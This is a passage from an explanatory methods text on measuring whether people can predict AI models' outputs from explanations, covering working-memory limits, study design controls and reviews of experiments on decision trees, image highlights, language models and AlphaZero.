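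For a study that included the dog-face unit, the completed version might read:

> English-speaking adults with no training in machine learning will study one-sentence descriptions of 50 units chosen at random from one layer, spending 30 seconds on each. For each unit, they will predict which of two photographs produces the higher activation. They will have 10 seconds per question and may look at the description while answering. The photographs will be drawn at random from a set that the network did not see in training, excluding pairs with equal activations. The score will be the percentage of correct choices, averaged over people, units and pairs. A control group of different people from the same population will answer the same questions without the descriptions. The smallest gain over the control group that would matter for choosing which units to label by hand is 10 percentage points.

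## Allowing for limits of memory, time and attention

In the planned dog-face study, people get 30 seconds with each description and 10 seconds per question, and they can reread the description while they answer. Changing any of these settings could change the score, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once, calculate slowly and overlook things in plain view. For the same reasons, they may be unable to use an explanation even if it is accurate.

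### Working memory and cognitive load

*Working memory* is the ability to keep information in mind and work with it, as when someone adds two prices without writing them down. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that it holds about seven items, and papers on explanations still cite his figure. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives a later estimate of four items, plus or minus one, and says they last only 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them.

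The items are *chunks*, groups that a person remembers as one item. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, mention the acronyms IBM and CIA, which let a reader store six letters as two chunks. People can also group unfamiliar items on the spot, but these groups generally help less than familiar ones. "Eyes, snout, fur and tongue" is one chunk for anyone who has seen a dog. A unit that responds to a diagonal edge, a green patch, a row of dots and a dark corner has a description almost as short, but those four parts could fill a person's working memory.

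Psychologists disagree about what happens when people have too much to remember. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two theories. In one, people store about four items precisely and lose the rest. In the other, they store everything, but less precisely as the number of items grows. If people have to recall the thresholds in a decision tree, such as the 11 in "is the alcohol content above 11?", the first theory predicts that they will know some thresholds and guess at others. The second predicts that they will be slightly wrong about all of them, and so will make most of their mistakes about the tree's output on inputs close to a threshold.

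People also mix up the things they remember. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on word lists and found that when they gave a wrong word, it was usually another from the same list and very rarely one that was not on it. They remembered the words but lost track of which went where. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, quote a participant who seems to have made this kind of mistake with a decision tree, comparing a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72.

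People are also limited in how many variables they can relate to one another. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) asked participants to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the values of the others. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland (2005), so the general public may find such problems at least as hard. Most people might therefore be unable to predict when a unit activates if it responds only to a particular interaction of five properties, even if they have a perfect description of it. But Halford and colleagues chose problems that are hard to break into smaller steps. A person who can deal with the properties one at a time may manage many more than four.

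*Cognitive load* is the mental resources that a task demands. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues, 2026) divides it into *intrinsic* load, which comes from the complexity of the material, and *extraneous* load, which comes from how the material is presented. If a unit's description is on one page and the test photographs are on another, people have to remember the description while they look at the photographs. This adds extraneous load, so a low score could reflect the layout of the study rather than the unit.

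### A tree with a million leaves

Lipton's two measures of difficulty, the size of the whole model and the work needed for one prediction, can be very far apart. Take a full decision tree of depth 20, in which every path has 20 yes-or-no questions. It has

$$2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576 \text{ leaves} \quad\text{and}\quad 2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575 \text{ questions},$$

but any single prediction uses only 20 of those questions. The two measures differ by a factor of more than 50,000.

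To turn these numbers into time, one can assume that finding and reading each number takes one second, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did in their computer model of how people use explanations. A comparison would then take about two seconds, because it requires two numbers, the threshold and the input's value.

| Task | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for one input | 20 | 40 seconds |
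| Find one answer to change that reverses the output | Up to 190 more | About 6 minutes |
| Go through every question once | 1,048,575 | About 73 eight-hour days |

The figure of 190 holds if each question on the path concerns a different yes-or-no property. If the person reverses the first answer, they have 19 further questions to follow; if they reverse the second, they have 18, and so on. The numbers from 19 down to 0 add up to 190.

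For forward simulation with the tree in view, difficulty should depend mainly on the 20 comparisons along the path. The working-memory limit of four chunks matters little, because the person has to remember only their place in the tree. But mistakes accumulate, so someone who gets each comparison right 99 per cent of the time will follow the whole path correctly only $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent, of the time.

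The size of a decision tree is the relevant measure when a person has to answer from memory or say whether the tree ever does something, such as rejecting an applicant because of their postcode. In a tree with a million leaves, following one path shows the person only one of them. They could score perfectly on forward simulation for a week and still know almost nothing about the tree as a whole. So a claim that people understand the tree should be judged by the tree's size, even if they can follow any path they are given.

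People struggle to remember even far smaller trees. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested 340 people on two networks, one that classified wines and one that classified mushrooms. Some participants received a decision tree of depth two or three, with at most seven questions, as an explanation. With the tree in view, they predicted 78.7 per cent of the mushroom network's outputs and 74.8 per cent of the wine network's. Without it, they scored 63.9 per cent on both. Other participants received a list of weights, one for each property of the input, and their scores did not differ significantly when the list was out of view. Some of them seem to have remembered only which properties pushed towards which answer, which was often enough to predict the output.

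### Running small models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability in Lipton's strict sense by asking people to carry out a model's calculations. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the responses of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs turned into a yes or no) and a very small neural network. The models had two to five inputs, which were made up so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

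For the logistic regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through every multiplication and addition, and could use a calculator. They then saw a slightly altered input and had to give the model's new answer, this time without blanks for redoing the calculation. The researchers balanced the questions so that guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on either task.

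| Model | Original input | Altered input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did not do significantly better than chance on altered inputs to the network, even though its whole calculation was small enough to fit on a worksheet. Some participants took more than 30 minutes to simulate the network, and Slack and colleagues suspect that these participants would have given up if they had not feared losing their payment.

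Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model performed on each input, to measure the work involved. For all the models, people took longer when the count was higher. Their accuracy clearly fell with higher counts only for the trees, perhaps because the other two models covered a narrower range of counts or because some people had misunderstood the worksheet. People consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. But no other kind of model in the study was that large, so people could have failed because the models were networks rather than because of the number of operations.

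The count measures the work per prediction, not the size of the model. In Slack and colleagues' example, a path of five questions took 17 operations and a path of ten took 32, so each extra question adds three. At that rate, a prediction from the tree with a million leaves takes only 62 operations, well below the suggested limit.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Two models may not be equally hard to simulate even if they need the same number of steps. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied *decision sets*, which are lists of independent if-then rules. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, again so that people would not rely on what they already knew. In six experiments with 150 recruits each, participants predicted the model's recommendation, checked a suggested one, or said whether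 changing one fact would change whether a suggestion was correct.

Lage and colleagues varied three kinds of complexity. They lengthened the rules or added more of them, repeated the relevant facts in more rules, and introduced new intermediate concepts, which they called cognitive chunks. A concept might stand for a combination such as "coughing and tired, or feverish". Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, compared with about one second for each extra rule and about two for each extra item in a rule's conclusion. Repetition had no statistically significant effect. The comparison is a little unfair because one concept can contain several conditions, but it does suggest that the number of rules is a poor measure of difficulty.

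People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rule spelled out the conditions. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. Memory research implies that a name might help by turning several conditions into one chunk, but an invented name is not a familiar chunk like IBM, and readers have to look it up until they learn it. Labels for units could have the same drawback if researchers make up terms such as "type-B texture" and define them elsewhere.

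None of the three kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. Participants had been told to put accuracy first and speed second, so they appear to have coped with harder rules by taking longer. If Lage and colleagues had recorded only accuracy, they might have concluded that complexity made no difference.

### When seeing the model makes people miss its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model that added up weighted features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw the weights or did not. The researchers had constrained the models to give the same predictions for nearly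 all the apartments, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new one. Their average errors were:

| | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shown | $132,000 | $261,000 |
| Weights hidden | $206,000 | $239,000 |

Seeing two weights helped people simulate the model of apartment prices. But people who saw eight did worse than the other three groups taken together, even though they had all the information they needed to calculate the exact answer. Multiplying and adding eight numbers in one's head may be so hard that people do better by forming an impression from past predictions.

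The experiment ended with two odd apartments that the model overpriced. One had three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, although the researchers had expected the weights to make the mistake easier to catch. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

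The effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which people priced every apartment themselves before they met the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that this had made people look at each apartment more carefully, and that the weights had distracted those in the earlier experiments. They tested the idea on 800 more people by adding a warning that an apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people who did not see them. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

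The two-feature model with visible weights was the easiest to simulate, yet showing its weights made people worse at noticing a large mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to an overload of visual information, which they distinguish from the load on working memory. "Overload" seems a strong word, since the model in the fourth experiment had only two weights. People may have looked at the weights instead of the apartment. The warning may also have worked partly as a hint that the model was wrong. Whatever the cause, a study of explanations meant for people who check a model's work should test whether they catch errors as well as whether they can predict outputs.

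### Networks with millions of units

These experiments used short explanations or models small enough to display, so applying their results to large networks is an extrapolation. Nobody can execute a large network by hand, and studying every unit separately would also take too long. If one person took 30 seconds to read each unit's description and 100 seconds to answer ten test questions about it, a million units would require about 18 years of full-time work.

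One solution is to study a random sample. A few hundred units can give a reasonable estimate of the proportion that people can predict, but they give little information about rare units. If 100 of the million units do something dangerous, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including any of them.

The other solution is to give people a summary that imitates the network, such as a small tree or a short list of weights, although its errors limit how well they can do. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose test cases so that their summaries agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time. Someone who followed a summary perfectly would have scored 90 per cent, but the best-performing group averaged 78.7 per cent. That group lost 10 points because the summary was inaccurate and about 11 because people did not follow it perfectly. A more detailed summary might be more accurate but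 harder to follow.

People may fail to predict an AI system's decisions even when the explanation is fully correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested explanations that highlighted the parts of a data series an AI system had relied on. Making the highlighting moderately less correct reduced participants' accuracy at predicting the system's decisions, but even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted them well.

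### Setting the conditions of a study

A *time limit* should match the intended use. Without one, some people will spend half an hour on a question that a real user would abandon, but if the limit is very short, they will guess. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that people under time pressure preferred guessing to leaving a question unanswered. A sensible approach is to run a pilot without a limit and then choose one that lets most people finish.

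The *number of items on screen* can exceed four if people can look back at them, since the limit of four applies to what they must remember. The number they have to compare still matters, though. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which discusses explanations that use typical examples from tables of data, warns that many methods produce more examples than lay people can handle, and calls for experiments on how the number affects accuracy and speed. A researcher could run one by showing different groups 4, 8 or 16 example images.

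Adding material does not always make a task feel harder. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used NASA-TLX, a questionnaire for rating the demands of a task. Participants' average rating of mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 when they received explanations written as rules, although practice with the task may account for some of the drop. Length and format can still be a burden. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the raw step-by-step reasoning of the language model DeepSeek R1 as less interpretable than summaries of it. Both results are people's impressions, so they can't replace a test of prediction.

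*Practice trials* ensure that people understand the task, but using them to exclude participants changes the population being studied. Lage and colleagues gave everyone up to two sets of three practice questions and dropped those who never got a full set right. They also dropped six people who took over five minutes on one question, which left 367 of the 900 recruits. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people with a comprehension test and kept 340. The scores in both studies come from people who are better than average at such tasks, so reports should give the number excluded. If practice includes feedback on the model's answers, the group without the explanation needs the same feedback, because people can learn from it.

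Allowing notes and tools changes which ability the study measures. Pen, paper and a calculator are appropriate if the claim is that people can execute a model, but less so if it is that people can form a quick impression of what a unit does. Researchers who recruit online can't fully check what participants use or how hard they try, so it is safer to state what is allowed and ask participants afterwards what they did.

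Overload often shows up in response times before it affects accuracy. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), people completed industrial tasks at three levels of complexity. They took substantially longer at each higher level, but most of the loss in accuracy came between the second and the third. Overloaded people may also fall back on shortcuts. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to change an input so that the network's output would reverse, some reused a change they had made to an earlier input. Using a computer model, the researchers attributed about 43 per cent of answers from people with decision trees to this habit. It is therefore worth checking the data for repeated answers.

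*Fatigue* is harder to identify because people learn as they tire. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), which tested 40 people under supervision and 220 online, participants began their solutions faster as the session went on, but their accuracy fell slightly. Learning would explain the speed but not the decline, so they may have been tired or less careful. Sessions can be long enough for fatigue to matter. Participants in the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues took an average of 51 minutes to answer 80 questions. Randomising the order of the questions prevents fatigue from lowering the scores of whichever units come last. Researchers can then also compare accuracy in the first and last quarters of the session, and shorten the session if accuracy falls.

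## Separating what people were shown from what they already knew

Suppose a model labels photographs as "dog" or "wolf" and is right 90 per cent of the time. A participant in a simulatability study ignores the model and simply says which animal is in each photograph. They are also right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. Since there are only two labels, they agree with the model whenever both are right or both are wrong:

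$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

The participant correctly predicts 82 per cent of the model's outputs without knowing anything about the model. If they had seen an explanation first, a careless researcher might attribute this accuracy to the explanation.

Now suppose the researcher picks test photographs so that the model is right about half of them and wrong about the other half. The participant agrees with the model on 90 per cent of the photographs it gets right, but on only 10 per cent of those it gets wrong:

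$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$$

Knowing about animals no longer helps. Someone who is right with probability $p$ scores $0.5p+0.5(1-p)$, which is 0.5 whatever $p$ is.

People's mistakes are rarely independent of a model's, because both find a blurred photograph hard. If the participant is right about 93 per cent of the photographs that the model gets right, but only 63 per cent of those it gets wrong, they are still right 90 per cent of the time overall. They now score 65 per cent on the balanced set, again with no knowledge of the model. Balancing therefore reduces the problem but may not remove it, so the study still needs a no-explanation baseline.

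Balancing also makes the model's mistakes far more common than they are in ordinary use. Someone who predicts 90 per cent of the model's correct outputs and 40 per cent of its mistakes scores 65 per cent on the balanced set but would score 85 per cent on everyday photographs. It is therefore best to report the two accuracies separately. The accuracy on mistakes matters most to someone whose job is to catch them.

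For a single unit, a researcher can balance the examples by whether the obvious guess is right, since the unit has no right answer to balance by. For the invented dog-face unit, this means including some dogs that don't activate it and some other things that do.

### Comparing people with and without the explanation

People in the baseline condition should see everything that the others see except the explanation, including any example inputs with the model's outputs.

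A researcher can test the same people before and after they see the explanation, or compare two randomly assigned groups. Testing the same people twice cancels out differences in ability, but they may improve through practice or get worse through fatigue. Suppose accuracy rises from 60 to 72 per cent after people see an explanation, while a control group that takes both tests without seeing it rises from 60 to 66. Subtracting the 6 points due to practice from the 12-point rise leaves a gain of 6 points from the explanation.

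Some explanations give away the answer, so people can predict a model's output without understanding the model. LIME, for example, approximates a model's behaviour near one input, and its explanation includes a predicted output. Experimenters can avoid this problem by explaining some inputs and testing people on others, without explaining the test inputs. If an explanation doesn't depend on the test input, people can keep it in view while they answer. "This unit responds to dogs", for instance, is the same explanation for every photograph.

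People should also have to answer every question. If they can skip questions, a rule that covers only a tenth of the inputs may seem excellent because people will answer only when it applies.

### Tests on film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal were the first to combine all these controls, in their study of film-review and income classifiers. Each classifier had two possible outputs (a positive or negative review, and an income above $50,000 or not) and was right a little over 80 per cent of the time. The study compared five kinds of explanation:

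- *LIME* listed five features of the input, such as words, with a weight for each.
- *Anchor* gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output would very probably stay the same.
- *Prototype* showed the most similar case from a small set that the model had learned to use for comparison.
- *Decision boundary* changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
- *Composite* combined the other four, but showed only the last step of the decision boundary explanation.

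In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's response to edited inputs, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The forward test used equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, so that guessing the true label, or always giving the same answer, would be right 50 per cent of the time. In the counterfactual test, each edit had an even chance of changing the output.

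The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Each response appears twice, once under its type of data and once under its type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
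| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 results, LIME on income records and prototypes in the counterfactual test, are clearly above zero. Even if none of the explanations had worked, about one result in 20 would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. The study was also small. Its 32 students completed 39 tests in total, and some combinations of method and data had only about three tests. Most of the intervals include gains of 10 points or more, so the other explanations may have helped too.

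The composite explanation combined the other four but was no better overall, possibly because it overloaded participants. Some participants also said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples, which they could not consult during the forward test.

One film review shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The classifier labeled a review containing the word "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that this word made a positive output very likely. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied, so participants could not use it to predict that the output would become negative. Participants gave 13 responses to this question after seeing explanations of various kinds, and only 7 were right.

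Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, from 1 to 7. LIME and composite explanations had the highest average ratings for both film reviews and income records, though composites did not clearly improve accuracy. When a rating rose from 4 to 5, the expected change in accuracy was between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. Both ranges include zero, so the ratings did not clearly predict accuracy, though a weak relationship is still possible.

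### Highlighted images

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected to this design because every participant took the test first without explanations and then with them, so any improvement could be partly due to practice. Practice can't explain why most of the changes were so small, but it might have contributed to the two clear gains.

In their own study of image classifiers, Colin and colleagues assigned each participant to a single condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for seven new ones, then repeated this twice with different images. Some also studied images with highlights produced by one of six methods for marking the regions that influenced the output. Nobody saw highlights on the test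 images. Participants could look back at the images they had studied, so the test did not depend on memory.

Another control group saw highlights that marked whatever stood out in the image and had nothing to do with the model. These highlights acted like a placebo in a drug trial, because any highlighting might make people pay more attention. The table averages accuracy over the three rounds.

| Task | No highlights | Unrelated highlights | Best method |
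|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 60% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The researchers balanced the images by whether the classifier was correct, so people who simply named the animal would do badly. Highlights on the background revealed what the model was using. The researchers did not balance the leaf images, because they expected few online participants to know the difference between Betulaceae and Celastraceae. Three of the six methods clearly helped on each task, but only SmoothGrad helped on both. Grad-CAM, the best method for huskies, was not clearly better than no highlights for leaves.

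No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that highlights show where the model's evidence is but not what it consists of. If a highlight covers a fox's ear, people still have to work out whether the ear's shape, colour or size matters. In support of this, they found that methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But the comparison covers only three tasks, which differ in many other ways. A standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help.

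They also concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the differences they based this on are too small and inconsistent to settle the matter. People who saw unrelated highlights scored three or four points lower than those who saw no highlights on two of the three tasks, and slightly higher on the leaves.

### Using one's own answer as a guide

People seem to start from their own answer when they predict a model's. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, call this *belief projection*. They showed people 89 photographs and asked which of two labels, one of them always the true label, an image classifier had given each one. People who saw no explanation chose the true label 73 per cent of the time, but the classifier had given that label to only 30 of the 89 photographs.

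These figures alone don't prove that people were projecting. The researchers deliberately included many photographs that the classifier got wrong, and 73 per cent might be a sensible guess about the accuracy of image classifiers in general. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) provides better evidence. It found that people were more likely to expect a correct answer on photographs they found easy themselves. Someone who merely believed that classifiers are usually right would be equally likely to expect a correct answer on every photograph.

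Yang and colleagues also proposed a formula for how people respond to highlights:

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}$$

Here $P(c\mid x)$ is how likely people think it is that the model gave label $c$ to photograph $x$, before they see any highlights. The term $p(e\mid c,x)$ is how likely they would be to highlight the region $e$ that was highlighted for them if they were justifying that label themselves. The result, $P(c\mid e,x)$, is their belief after seeing the highlights. For one photograph in the study, the options were "toaster" and "quill". Suppose people think there is an 80 per cent chance that the model's label was "toaster", but they would be 16 times as likely to highlight the region they are shown to justify "quill" as to justify "toaster". Their belief in "toaster" falls to $0.8/(0.8+0.2\times16)$, or 20 per cent.

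To test the formula, the researchers took the starting beliefs from the group without explanations and asked other people to draw the regions they expected to matter for each label. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the answers of people who saw highlights, and were more accurate than the starting beliefs alone.

According to this theory, an explanation corrects people when it differs from the one they would have given. The highlights raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on photographs the classifier got wrong, and lowered it by about 3 on those it got right. A classifier can reach the right label from an odd part of a photograph, which leads people to expect a mistake. An average over both kinds of photograph depends heavily on how many of each the researcher included.

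*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) found projection in a very different task. The researchers asked 300 people to make nine economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then to predict the average choice of GPT-4o, a language model choosing on a user's behalf. People gave away 27 tokens on average and predicted that the model would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. In one gamble, people expected the model to bet slightly more than they did, but it bet far less.

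People who gave away more tokens also tended to predict that the model would give more. Someone who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted about 3.5 tokens more than other people did. Since everyone was predicting the same number, these differences could only add error. The pattern also appeared in a tenth problem that people had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers. Experience with AI did not clearly reduce the pattern.

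Some of this projection may be reasonable, because participants knew the model was acting for a human user and so had grounds to expect human-like choices. In a second experiment, people projected their choices onto other people to about the same degree, but their predictions were much more accurate. Starting from one's own answer may work well for predicting people but badly for predicting models that behave differently. A model that made more human-like choices would be easier to predict, even if people understood it no better.

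A simple way to detect projection is to ask people for their own answer as well as their prediction of the model's. The researcher can then look separately at the inputs where a person's own answer differs from the model's, because those inputs show whether the person has learned about the model.

### Generalising from one answer to another

People also assume that certain abilities go together. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example that one might expect a friend who is fussy about grammar to be good at constructing sentences too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested whether people reason about language models in this way. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, then revised their estimate. The researchers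 call the rule that leads from the observed answer to the revised estimate the *human generalisation function*. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A small language model could learn to predict which pairs would lead to a change. Its predictions were usually right, and it predicted more changes after wrong answers than after right ones.

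These expectations can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics, including the single-variable problems it gets wrong. The user gives the weaker model only arithmetic, so it makes fewer mistakes in practice.

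The researchers tested eight language models available at the time for this effect. For a user who would rely on a model whenever its chance of being right seemed better than even, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569. For a user who required 99 per cent confidence, it came last. This reversal is weak evidence, because the scores at that threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the expectations in this comparison came from the small language model's imitation of people. In a more striking individual failure, Llama-2, another of the models, correctly tracked which football player was in which position after a series of swaps, then failed on a nearly identical question.

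Vafa and colleagues measured whether people expected a model to answer correctly, which is easier to predict than the answer itself. A person may be sure that a model will get a long multiplication wrong without knowing which wrong number it will give. The two predictions are equivalent only when there are two possible answers and the person knows which one is right.

In other studies, people also applied human patterns of ability to AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that the abilities did not. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants took about 30 points off an AI's rating when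 it missed someone who was barely visible near the tracks, and about 12 more when a human would easily have spotted the person.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) complicates this. The researchers showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. As expected, more errors led to lower bids. But people who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

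These people may still have started out expecting the tool to find simple diagrams easier. The examples ran from simple to complex or the reverse, so the pattern of errors was easy to notice. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people are comfortable with an unfamiliar pattern once it is clear to them. The bids also measure people's willingness to use the tool, which is only indirectly related to their ability to predict its errors. On a questionnaire, errors on simple diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI slightly more than errors on complex ones. Together, the studies suggest that people start out expecting human patterns of error and can give up that expectation when the evidence is easy to see.

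### Concepts that people lack

Prior knowledge can help only if people have a concept that matches what the representation encodes. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network's activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess network. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may encode the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, or something chess players have no name for.

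In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such unnamed concepts and tried to teach them to people. They searched AlphaZero's network for directions with higher values along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along inferior lines. They kept a direction only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The first filter alone removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

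The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
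| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they matched 25 per cent of AlphaZero's moves before teaching and 47 per cent afterwards. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen profitably a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles based on this concept before teaching, and two of four afterwards.

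It is less clear that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged them to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level look for such moves anyway. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they checked for general learning by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. The grandmaster study had no similar check, such as a control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same final test.

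AlphaZero's moves are usually excellent, so a grandmaster can also match them by ignoring the model and just finding a good move. Researchers can hardly balance the test between correct and incorrect moves, because AlphaZero is stronger than anyone who could mark its mistakes. The grandmasters' low scores before teaching suggest that ordinary skill was not enough for most of these puzzles. But they only had to find AlphaZero's moves, not predict the value of the direction in the network. They may have learned to play more like AlphaZero without being able to say in which positions that value would be high.

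### Whether to test before or after teaching

The study's first set of puzzles alone would have made AlphaZero's concepts seem much harder to predict than they were after a little teaching. A test before teaching measures how well a representation fits the concepts people already have, and a test afterwards measures how well it fits the concepts they can learn. Which test matters more depends on how the model will be used. Customers who get no training need a model they can predict from the start, whereas an auditor might reasonably spend a week learning how a model behaves.

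When the budget allows, it is best to test people several times as they learn. Colin and colleagues did this for the husky classifier. People who saw Grad-CAM highlights scored 78 per cent after 5 images, 86 per cent after 10 and 84 per cent after 15. Those who saw no highlights scored 56, 66 and 63 per cent. Both groups had stopped improving after 10 images, so the highlights probably did more than help people learn faster.

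Teaching has to use the model that people will be tested on. In the study by He and colleagues, people who often used AI were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices than people who rarely did. The test also needs new inputs, so that people can't succeed by remembering the ones they studied.

A score after teaching means little unless the study also states how long the teaching took and who received it. Four puzzles per concept were enough to help some of the best chess players in the world, but a beginner might learn nothing from them. With enough lessons, people might even learn to predict a unit whose behaviour follows no simple pattern. A study could instead fix the score, for example at 80 per cent correct on a balanced test set, and report how many examples people from a given population need to reach it.

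## Testing whether people can predict a single unit in an image network

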